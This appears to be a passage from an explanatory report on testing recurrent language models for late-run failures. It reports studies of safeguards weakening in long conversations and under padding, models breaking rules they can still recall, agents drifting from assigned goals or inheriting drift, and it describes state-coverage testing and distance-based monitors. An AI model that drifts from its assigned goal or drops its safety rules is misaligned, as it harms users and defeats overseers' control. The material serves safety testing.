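| Harmless requests selected for their effect | Phi-4: up to 70%; Qwen3: up to 83% |

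The researchers took the figures for the harmless remark from the checkpoint in each run with the highest misalignment on separate validation questions, so the figures describe the worst part of each run. Even so, the change was large and took only about 80 updates in Phi-4 and 120 in Qwen3. Scores on grade-school mathematics and on following explicit instructions did not fall, so a developer who tracked only ability would have missed the change.

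The control with a frozen teacher suggests that small shifts accumulated because the teacher moved along with the student. As a rough illustration, suppose the remark raises the teacher's log-odds of complying by 0.1 compared with the student's. If the teacher is frozen, a student that starts at 26% compliance stops at 28%, where it matches the teacher. If the teacher moves too, the student can gain another 0.1 each time it catches up, and 38 such gains take it to 94%. Abdel Sadek and colleagues treat this explanation as a hypothesis, though they did find that the models moved steadily away from their original behaviour, mostly in the first few tokens of an answer. Larger models were not safer, since within the Qwen3 family compliance fell slightly in the smallest model (0.6 billion parameters) and rose by 64 points in the largest (32 billion).

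A model with test-time training usually discards its updates at the next reset. It also learns from the tokens in its context, not from a teacher's probabilities. In that respect it is closer to the control with ordinary fine-tuning, in which compliance did not rise. But the answers in that control stayed the same throughout, whereas an agent with test-time training would keep learning from new text it had generated with its changed weights. Nobody seems to have measured refusals in such an agent.

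### Safeguards in long conversations

More evidence comes from models that are not known to have recurrent layers. OpenAI acknowledged in *Helping people when they need it most* (August 2025) that ChatGPT's safeguards work more reliably in short exchanges and that parts of its safety training may degrade as a conversation grows. For example, ChatGPT might correctly point to a crisis hotline when a user first mentions suicidal intent, but give an answer that goes against its safeguards after many messages. OpenAI did not give failure rates or say how long such conversations were.

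OpenAI reported improvements after later updates. In *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025), it estimated that its latest models were more than 95% reliable in long conversations chosen because they were likely to cause failures. *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) reported that safe responses in long single conversations had improved by 50% in suicide and self-harm cases and by 16% in cases of harm to others. Without the starting rates, these two percentages do not show how many failures remained.

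The 2026 update also trained ChatGPT to detect when earlier messages change the meaning of a later request. Because earlier messages can change the right answer, a test that repeats a question at increasing depth isolates the effect of depth only if the earlier text leaves that answer the same.

*When Refusals Fail* (Hadeliya, Jauhar and colleagues, 2025) met this condition by adding padding to fixed tasks from AgentHarm, a set of harmful and harmless jobs for agents with simulated tools. The padding was up to 200,000 tokens of random text, fiction, encyclopedia articles or other task descriptions. The table gives the results for random padding placed after the task.

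| Model | Context limit | Refusals of harmful tasks | Performance on harmless tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-nano | 1 million | About 5%, rising to nearly 40% | Falls from 80% to 40% |
| Grok 4 Fast | 2 million | About 80%, falling substantially | Falls to zero |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 128,000 | Slightly lower at first, then a jump near the limit | Falls by 10 points |
| GPT-5 | 400,000 | Very high throughout | Stable up to 10,000; not tested further |

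It is unclear how far Grok's refusal rate fell, because the paper's abstract gives a rate of about 10% at 200,000 tokens and its main text gives half the original rate. The drop did not make Grok more dangerous in this test, because by then it could hardly complete any task. GPT-4.1-nano refused more often, but this may not reflect better safety, and Hadeliya and colleagues suspect that something other than safety training triggered many of these refusals. When they increased the padding to 800,000 tokens, refusals fell again while ability kept declining. Safety tests therefore need to measure safety at several context lengths, along with performance on harmless tasks at the same lengths.

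GPT-4.1-nano and Grok lost ability more slowly when the padding came before the task than when it came between the task and the model's response. The position of the padding might matter even more for a recurrent model, because text that comes after an instruction can weaken or overwrite it in memory, while earlier text can only leave less room for it.

### Remembering a rule without following it

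A model may break an earlier instruction because it has lost the instruction or because it has stopped applying it. Zhu and Yuan (2026), in *When LLMs Forget What They Believe*, separated these causes by splitting each conversation into two branches with the same history. In one branch, the model had to carry out a new request while following a rule given at the start of the conversation, such as always answering in three bullet points. In the other, it had to restate the rule.

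Across seven models tested at turns 3, 5, 7, 10 and 12, the average success rate hardly changed, from 90.9% at turn 3 to 90.0% at turn 12. But the models differed widely. DeepSeek-v4-Flash never failed, while Gemini-3.1-Pro succeeded only 62.4% of the time, and its success rate fell 10 points between turns 3 and 12. Gemini accounted for 47 of the roughly 79 failures among 875 answers.

In 88.6% of the failures, the model could still restate the rule (84.4% without Gemini). These conversations were short, and an answer also counted as a failure if it did not complete the immediate request, so the result applies only loosely to agents that run for days. It does show that a model can break a rule it can still recall, which a passkey test would not detect however long the text.

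### Goal drift in agents

Agents can also move away from the goal they were given, which researchers call goal drift. Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025), in *Technical Report*, measured it in a simulated investment firm. The agent's instructions set one goal, such as reducing carbon emissions, while messages from clients and colleagues pushed for another, such as profit. If φ is the share of its budget that an agent invests in line with its assigned goal, the drift score is

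$$GD = \max(0,\; \varphi_{\text{baseline}} - \varphi_{\text{test}})$$

An agent that invests 80% in line with its goal without pressure and 60% under pressure scores 0.2 for drift. All four models drifted to some extent. In the harder settings, the agent first pursued a temporary goal and then had to return to its original one. GPT-4o mini drifted substantially after 16 steps of pursuing the temporary goal, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet drifted very little even after 64 steps, or more than 90,000 tokens.

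Arike and colleagues then tested whether length itself caused the drift. They replaced the temporary phase with one equally long message that repeated a single token. Drift was much lower in nearly every case and rose only slightly with length. When they instead kept the user's messages but replaced all the agent's replies with meaningless sentences, drift rose as these exchanges accumulated. This suggests that agents drift mainly because they copy the pattern of their earlier replies, though most of the correlations behind this explanation were not statistically significant.

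Newer models drift less from their goals, but an unsuitable history can still cause them to drift. In *Inherited Goal Drift*, Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026) found almost no drift over 30 steps in recent models from OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and Alibaba. They then had each model take over after 30 steps by GPT-4o mini, which had already drifted. Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Gemini 2.5 Flash generally continued the drift, and only GPT-5.1 resisted it consistently across the different set-ups. A test of the same length in which each model wrote its own history would have missed almost all of this. For safety too, what the context contains can matter more than how many steps it covers.

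When Arike and colleagues asked agents to state their goal at the end of a run, the answers were fairly informative, since agents that had drifted more were more likely to name the wrong goal. In Zhu and Yuan's study, by contrast, a model that broke a rule in one branch could usually restate it correctly in the other. Arike and colleagues asked what the agent was pursuing, while Zhu and Yuan asked what it had been told. A test of honesty late in a run could ask both questions and compare the answers with what the model actually does.

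### Length or memory of fixed size

These failures can also occur in models without a fixed-size memory. A full-attention model keeps a record of every token in its context and can still fail to follow a rule or copy a bad pattern. If a recurrent model became less safe late in a run, that alone would not show that its memory was the cause.

A fair comparison needs a recurrent model and an attention model with the same training data and safety training. Both should answer the same questions after the same histories. If $s(t)$ is the share of safe answers after t tokens, the extra loss in the recurrent model is

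$$\left[s_{\text{rec}}(0) - s_{\text{rec}}(t)\right] - \left[s_{\text{att}}(0) - s_{\text{att}}(t)\right]$$

Suppose the attention model falls from 95% to 90% and the recurrent model from 95% to 80%. The attention model loses 5 points even with a full record, so 10 of the recurrent model's 15 lost points are specific to it. This estimate could be wrong if the attention model failed for reasons of its own, such as positions absent from its training. Zhu and Yuan's two branches would help to interpret the 10 points. If the recurrent model can no longer restate the rule, it has probably lost the rule from memory. If it still can, its late state is more likely interfering with how it applies the rule.

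A hybrid might behave like either type. Its attention layers can still read the opening instructions word for word, but in Amirkhanyan and Cheng's hybrids, slow channels in the recurrent layers seem to have disrupted the use of that word-for-word record. The same could happen to a safety rule even though the attention layers could still read it.

Fixed-size memory could also make some failures less likely. If agents drift because they copy many earlier examples of their own behaviour, a memory that lets those examples fade might reduce drift. The benefit would depend on whether the bad pattern faded faster than the original instruction. In a memory with uniform decay, the instruction fades first because it is older.

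## Measuring and widening the coverage of tests

A developer who wants to question a model late in a run first has to choose which late states to try. Software testers face a similar problem, because ordinary programs usually have too many possible inputs to try them all. They often measure code coverage, the share of a program's lines or branches that the tests have run, to find parts that no test has reached. Code coverage is of little use for a neural network, because nearly every input runs the same lines, so some researchers have instead counted the internal states that tests reach.

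### Dividing the states into cells

In *DeepCruiser*, Du, Xie and colleagues (2018) built such a measure for recurrent networks. They studied DeepSpeech, a speech-recognition network from Mozilla whose state has 2,048 numbers. They ran a fifth of the training data through it and recorded the state at every step, then used principal component analysis to find the three directions along which those states varied most. Ignoring all other directions, they divided each of the three into equal intervals to form a grid of boxes, and counted all states in the same box as one state.

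A grid with two directions, each divided into four intervals, can illustrate the measures. Suppose every training text takes the network through cells A, B, C, D and E in that order, and a test takes it through A, B, C and then F.

| Second direction | First direction: 0–1 | 1–2 | 2–3 | 3–4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3–4 | – | – | – | – |
| 2–3 | – | F | E | – |
| 1–2 | – | C | D | – |
| 0–1 | A | B | – | – |

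State coverage is the share of the training cells that the tests also visit. Boundary coverage is the share of cells visited just outside the training region. If $C_{\text{train}}$ and $C_{\text{test}}$ are the sets of visited cells, and $B_n$ contains the cells outside the training region but at most n steps from it, then

$$\text{state coverage} = \frac{|C_{\text{test}} \cap C_{\text{train}}|}{|C_{\text{train}}|}, \qquad \text{boundary coverage} = \frac{|C_{\text{test}} \cap B_n|}{|B_n|}$$

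The test visits three of the five training cells, so state coverage is 60%. Six other cells in the grid lie one step from a training cell, and the test visits only one of them, F, so one-step boundary coverage is 17%. Transition coverage is the share of moves between cells in training that the test repeats. The test repeats two of the four, A to B and B to C, so transition coverage is 50%.

These measures compare the states reached in tests with those reached in training. To check whether tests cover the states reached late in a run, a tester would instead compare the tests with long runs, weighting each cell by the time the model spends in it. If a deployed model spends 90% of a run in cells D and E, which this test misses, the test covers at most 10% of the run, even though it covers 60% of the training cells.

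### What the cell counts found

DeepCruiser also searches for new tests. It changes a recording's speed, pitch, volume or noise and runs the new version through the network. If the transcript is bad, DeepCruiser stores the new version as a failure. If the transcript is good and the new version reaches a new cell, DeepCruiser keeps it as a starting point for further changes. The table gives state coverage for 100 recordings and after 12 hours of this search.

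| Intervals per direction | Cells in the grid | Cells visited in training | Coverage at the start | Coverage after 12 hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1,000 | 553 | 26.1% | 43.2% |
| 20 | 8,000 | 3,291 | 20.1% | 40.5% |
| 50 | 125,000 | 40,589 | 12.3% | 36.2% |
| 100 | 1,000,000 | 263,106 | 5.5% | 28.4% |

The search raised coverage on every grid, but the starting coverage fell from 26% to 5.5% just because the cells were smaller. A coverage percentage therefore means little without the cell size.

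To see whether states were related to errors, Du and colleagues made 10,000 altered versions of recordings that the network had transcribed perfectly. Versions that shared fewer cells with the original tended to have more word errors. But a badly distorted recording would change both the state and the number of errors, so this correlation doesn't prove that reaching new cells uncovers faults.

*DeepStellar* (2019), a follow-up by the same group (Du, Xie and colleagues), tested this more directly with two small recurrent networks that classify handwritten digits. Each search started from 100 images and ran for six hours. The table gives the results for one of the networks.

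| Search method | State coverage | Transition coverage | Distinct failures found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep images that reach new cells | 97.8% | 53.4% | 87,596 |
| Keep images that make new transitions | 97.8% | 96.4% | 41,614 |
| Random changes, no guidance | 86.2% | 73.9% | 2,219 |

The search for new cells found about 39 times as many failures as random changes in this network and 3.5 times as many in the other, so guidance by coverage clearly helped. But ranking these test sets by transition coverage would put the one that found the most failures last. The search for new cells found twice as many failures as the search with the highest transition coverage, yet its own transition coverage was lower than that of random changes.

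Boundary coverage stayed at 2% or less in all these experiments, even with inputs designed to fool the networks. It might be higher in long runs, since Mamba-2's state spread out once inputs exceeded its training length. Boundary cells are therefore a natural place to look for late states, but these experiments used short inputs and could not test whether late states fall there.

Golshanrad and Faghih (2024), in *DeepCover*, replaced the grid with clusters of nearby states, so the regions follow the states the network actually reaches. One speech network visited 187,660 cells on a DeepStellar-style grid, but DeepCover described the same network with 25 clusters. They also added six coverage measures, based mainly on the region where an input ends and the answer the network gives there.

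Golshanrad and Faghih created 1,000 test sets of 1,000 inputs and compared the network's accuracy in the regions each coverage measure targets with its overall accuracy. Accuracy differed significantly in the regions targeted by most of the new measures, while results for the older state coverage measure were mixed. The comparison shows that some regions are harder or easier for the network, but not that test sets with higher coverage find more faults.

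### Does higher coverage find more faults?

Most of the evidence on this question concerns image networks and an older measure, neuron coverage, which *DeepXplore* (2017) introduced. Neuron coverage is the share of a network's neurons that at least one test activates above a threshold. A standard set of 10,000 handwritten digit images activated between 57.7% and 83.6% of the neurons in three networks, so the measure can reveal neurons that a large test set leaves inactive.

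Later studies found that coverage was a poor guide to faults. *There is Limited Correlation between Coverage and Robustness for Deep Neural Networks* (2019) found no significant correlation, or a weak negative one, between coverage and robustness. *Revisiting Deep Neural Network Test Coverage from the Test Effectiveness Perspective* (2020) found a correlation of −0.54 between one structural coverage measure and the share of adversarial inputs (inputs altered to cause errors) across 200 test sets of equal size. *Black-Box Testing of Deep Neural Networks Through Test Case Diversity* (2021) also concluded that coverage measures are not a good indicator of how many faults a test set detects.

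*Structural Coverage Criteria for Neural Networks Could Be Misleading* (2019) offers an explanation for the earlier successes. Adversarial inputs occur throughout the small cells that coverage measures define, while natural inputs are very sparse. A search that alters inputs to cause errors will therefore find many errors, whether or not it raises coverage. This does not fully explain the DeepStellar result, because the random search used the same kinds of changes and found fewer failures. However, the failures in that experiment occurred on altered images, not ordinary input.

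*Coverage-Guided Testing for Deep Learning Models* (Guo, Tao and colleagues, 2025), a review of 89 papers, describes a study in which surprise coverage rose with the number of errors in a test set, while measures based on neuron outputs did not. Surprise coverage measures how far a network's internal activity on a test lies from its activity on the training data, which is close to what a tester of late states wants to know. However, few of the reviewed papers studied recurrent networks.

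A coverage measure can also have mathematical faults, such as falling when tests are added. Kim, Humbatova and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting "Revisiting Neuron Coverage for DNN Testing"*, examined Neural Coverage, which measures how widely neuron outputs vary together. If two tests give a neuron the outputs 10 and −10, the variance is 100. Two more tests with outputs 5 and −5 lower it to 62.5, although the tests now cover more cases. The designers of Neural Coverage suggested counting only tests that raise the score, but then the result depends on the order of the tests. In Kim and colleagues' experiments, changing the order lowered the score by up to 10.4%. Using the spread of a recurrent model's states as a coverage score risks the same problem.

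Coverage is more useful for finding gaps in a test set than for grading it. If long runs often enter a region that no test has visited, the tester has a reason to test there. But the model may still fail in any region, even when the tests have visited all of them.

### When the state has millions of numbers

The recurrent state of Kimi K3 has about 109 million numbers, over 50,000 times as many as DeepSpeech's. At 32 bits per number, each state takes up about 430 megabytes, so saving the state after every token of a million-token run would take about 430 terabytes. Du and colleagues recorded about 90 billion numbers in their study of DeepSpeech, enough for only about 830 states of Kimi K3.

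Testers can reduce storage by saving fewer states, but choosing which directions to keep is harder. Principal component analysis keeps the directions in which the recorded states vary most. If those states come from short runs, it may drop the direction in which late states differ. Suppose tested states vary around zero by about 5 units in one direction and 0.1 in another. An analysis that keeps one direction will choose the first. A late state at (3, 5) will then appear at 3, among the tested states, although it is far outside their range in the second direction. In Mamba-2, a few channels accounted for most of the growth in one head's variance, so they could also dominate the directions the analysis keeps and hide smaller changes elsewhere.

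Keeping more directions would instead make almost every new state look untested. With 30 directions and only two intervals on each, the grid has more than a billion cells, and a stream of 10 million tokens can visit at most 1% of them. *DeepStellar* had this problem with just six directions. On one speech network, the correlation between how much two recordings' cells overlapped and how much their transcripts differed weakened from −0.54 with 65,550 visited cells to −0.06 with 15.8 million.

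A separate small grid for each head would keep the number of cells manageable and show which heads had shifted. But Kimi K3 would need 6,624 grids, one for each recurrent head, and separate grids would miss unusual combinations of states that look ordinary in each head. Testers could also group saved states by behaviour, asking the same questions from each state and comparing the probabilities of the answers. This would ignore harmless differences, but it would find only differences that affect the answers to those questions. With test-time training, testers would also have to compare answers given after further updates.

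### What clean tests can prove

Suppose a model fails in a share p of test episodes. The probability that n independent episodes all pass is $(1-p)^n$. After n passes, the usual 95% upper bound on p is the value at which this probability drops to 5%:

$$p_{\max} = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

If 3,000 episodes of 2,048 tokens all pass, the bound is about 0.1% per episode. That sounds low, but a stream of 10,485,760 tokens contains 5,120 stretches of the same length. If each stretch failed independently at the highest rate the tests allow, the probability of at least one failure in the stream would be

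$$1 - (1 - 0.001)^{5120} \approx 99\%$$

The model may be much more reliable than this, but the tests don't rule out a failure rate at which almost every such stream would contain a failure. To lower the bound for the whole stream to 1%, a tester would need about 1.5 million episodes without a failure.

Even that calculation assumes that later stretches behave like the first one. If late states differ, the 3,000 passes give no information about them. A model that always works for its first 2,048 tokens and always fails after 100,000 would pass every episode, and it would also pass another million episodes of the same length.

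The test episodes must also resemble those in deployment. Testing on 3,000 episodes of encyclopedia text does not bound the failure rate on source code, and 3,000 near-copies of one prompt provide far less evidence than 3,000 independent tests.

### One long run or many short ones

The 3,000 episodes contain 6,144,000 tokens, less than a single stream of 10 million. A tester could use the same number of tokens for fewer, longer runs. The last column gives the highest failure rate per run that is consistent with every run passing.

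| Runs | Tokens per run | Upper bound on failures per run (95%) |
|---|---|---|
| 3,000 | 2,048 | 0.1% |
| 48 | 128,000 | 6% |
| 6 | 1,024,000 | 39% |
| 1 | 6,144,000 | 95% |

One long run without a failure gives very little evidence of how often such runs fail, but it is a good test for a collapse that happens in nearly every long run and that short episodes would miss entirely. The tester can also track loss, recall and the state during the run to see when they change.

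The short episodes are better at finding failures that depend on the opening text, because they contain 3,000 different openings and the long run has only one. They can also run in parallel. In a hybrid model, long runs use more compute per token because the attention layers attend to more text.

If all stretches behaved alike, testing full streams and testing short episodes would take the same number of tokens. Bounding the failure rate of a 10-million-token stream at 1% would take about 299 full streams or 1.5 million short episodes, both about 3.1 billion tokens. But only the full streams would still support the bound if late stretches behaved differently. When fewer tokens are available, a sensible approach is to use a few long runs to find the depths at which something changes, and then run most of the tests at those depths.

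### The Patriot battery at Dhahran

A system can fail when it runs for longer than its developers expected. On February 25, 1991, for example, a Patriot air-defence battery in Dhahran, Saudi Arabia, failed to track an incoming Scud missile, which struck an army barracks and killed 28 American soldiers. In *Patriot Missile Defense* (1992), the US General Accounting Office traced the failure to the battery's software.

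The Patriot counted time in tenths of a second from when it was switched on. To predict where a missile would appear next, the computer converted this count to seconds, but its 24-bit registers made the result slightly too small. The error grew in proportion to the running time and shifted the area the radar searched for the missile.

| Hours of continuous running | Error in seconds | Shift of the search area |
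|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0034 | 7 metres |
| 8 | 0.0275 | 55 metres |
| 20 | 0.0687 | 137 metres |
| 48 | 0.1648 | 330 metres |
| 100 | 0.3433 | 687 metres |

The system could no longer track a Scud after running for about 20 hours, and the battery at Dhahran had been running for more than 100 hours. A one-hour test would have shown a shift of 7 metres, about a twentieth of the shift at which tracking failed.

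The designers had expected the Patriot to stay at one site for only a few hours. Two weeks before the attack, Israeli data showed a 20% shift after eight hours. Army officials wrote a correction but assumed that other users did not run the system for that long. They did not use the data to calculate when tracking would fail, although a simple proportion gives 20 hours. On February 21 they warned users about "very long run times" without saying how long that was. The corrected software reached Dhahran the day after the attack.

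The comparison has limits, because the clock error was a fixed arithmetic fault, while a recurrent model's late failures come from what it has learned. The Patriot's error was also easier to predict, since it grew linearly and eight hours of data were enough to project the rest. The size of Mamba-2's state stayed level for thousands of tokens before it grew sevenfold, so extrapolating from the early measurements would have given a badly wrong answer. A useful limit on a recurrent model's run length would therefore come from testing the model directly at that length, and its developer would have to tell users the limit in tokens.

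### Resetting at the tested length

Restarting the Patriot took 60 to 90 seconds and reset its clock to zero, so a restart every few hours would have prevented the problem. Operators can similarly clear a language model's memory before it passes the longest tested length. This is the only practical option that firmly limits the age of the state.

The main drawback of resetting the memory is lost content. Suppose tests reach 100,000 tokens, and the software clears the memory at that point and gives the model the last 20,000 tokens again. The model then rereads 20,000 tokens for every 80,000 new ones, which adds 25% to its reading. It loses anything older unless the software also supplies a summary. Compaction in products such as Kimi K3 already works much like this, though developers use it mainly to save space rather than to keep the model within tested states.

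Resetting the recurrent state limits its age but not its content, so some tests also have to start from summaries. In a hybrid model, the software has to clear the attention record as well as the recurrent state. Clamping decay rates or tying fast weights to an anchor is less disruptive than a reset, but neither guarantees that the model stays in tested states.

### Starting tests from saved states

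Saving a model's state lets a tester run a long history once and then ask many questions from that point. For example, a tester might ask 100 questions after a million tokens of history, each in an episode of 2,048 tokens. The model would process about 100 million tokens if it reread the history for each question, but only about 1.2 million if it restored the saved state each time.

State Passing uses saved states in training, and serving programs already store and restore them to reduce computing time. In experiments with Delta N-gram, Wu came close to using saved states for evaluation by querying the model at several points in a long chain of writes, with the memory it had built up by then. For the recurrent states of large models, saved-state testing is still a proposal.

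Asking many questions from a few memory states can give false confidence. If failures depend mainly on the state, 3,000 questions from six saved states provide only six independent tests. If all six states pass, up to 39% of similar states could still cause failures, at 95% confidence. Sixty passing states would lower that limit to about 5%, but creating them would take about 60 million tokens if each needed its own million-token history.

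States from real use match a deployment best, but they can contain private text. In a hybrid model, the tester also has to save the attention record, which takes about 27 gigabytes on each processor for Kimi K3 at a million tokens. Saved states also go out of date when a developer retrains the slow weights, and the tester then has to process the histories again.

The Patriot case shows why records from real use matter. American commanders decided against attaching external data recorders because they feared the devices could shut the system down. Israeli commanders used the recorders, and the recordings revealed the problem.

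### Raising an alarm in unfamiliar states

A monitor can compare a live state with those from successful tests and raise an alarm if it is too far away. A simple distance in raw units would let the most variable directions dominate. The Mahalanobis distance, which some versions of surprise coverage use, adjusts for how much the tested states normally vary:

$$d(s) = \sqrt{(s-\mu)^\top \Sigma^{-1} (s-\mu)}$$

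Here μ is the average tested state and Σ describes how the values vary together. In the two-direction example, the late state (3, 5) is less than one standard deviation from the average in the first direction and 50 standard deviations from it in the second. The distance is therefore about 50, so the monitor would detect the shift that the one-direction grid missed.

The full formula is impractical for a large model. One head of Kimi K3 has 16,384 values, so Σ would contain about 134 million distinct entries, and estimating them would take more than 16,384 independent states. A monitor would have to use a few summary numbers per head and could miss changes that don't affect those numbers.

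Researchers have tried monitors on small, older recurrent networks. *DeepStellar* compared the cells an input visited with those of reference inputs that led to the same answer. Its score for separating adversarial from normal recordings (the area under the ROC curve, where 50% is chance and 100% is perfect) was 89% on a grid with 595 visited cells and 50% on a grid with 183,724. Golshanrad and Faghih trained a decision tree to predict errors from the path through their clusters and scored between 87% and 93%.

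The tree relied mostly on how often training examples that ended in the same cluster had received the same answer. This input had 78% of the total weight, compared with 5% for new transitions and 1% for new states. The images and voice commands were short and may have produced few unfamiliar states, so an alarm could still be useful in long runs. But the result suggests that distance alone may be a weak predictor of errors. Like a fixed limit on state size, a distance alarm could also flag a model that works well.

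False alarms also add up over a long run. If a monitor checks the state every 1,000 tokens and wrongly raises an alarm in 0.1% of checks, a million-token run has about a 63% chance of at least one false alarm, assuming the checks are independent. A stricter threshold would reduce false alarms but miss more real failures. For current large recurrent models, such alarms are still a proposal that needs testing.

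### Testing on varied histories

The options so far mostly concern how long a run has been. To cover differences in content, testers also need to vary the text that comes before a question. For example, five kinds of text, four lengths, three densities of facts, and two sources of history (the model itself or someone else) would make 120 combinations. Running 3,000 tests for each, enough to bound every failure rate at 0.1%, would take 360,000 tests.

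Software testers often shorten such a list by requiring every pair of settings to occur together at least once. In this example, 20 well-chosen combinations are enough. The tests would then include source code at the longest length and source code with many facts, but might not include source code with both, so they could miss a failure that requires three particular settings at once. Kim and colleagues describe a related method for image networks that measures how well tests cover combinations of learned input features. They note that the method's scores correlate strongly with fault detection.

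Researchers have tested models with varied histories, but not in a single systematic study of a recurrent model. Hadeliya and colleagues put different kinds of padding around harmful tasks, and Menon and colleagues gave agents a history in which another model had drifted from its goal. Both changes exposed behaviour that tests without them would have missed. However, testers can vary only the features they think of, so this approach can miss behaviour that depends on other features.

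A search like DeepCruiser's could help with that by altering a long history, restoring the model to the resulting state, and keeping the history for further changes if the state is unlike those already tested. The evidence on coverage is mixed, so testers should judge the search by the failures it finds on realistic text, and compare it with random changes using the same amount of compute.
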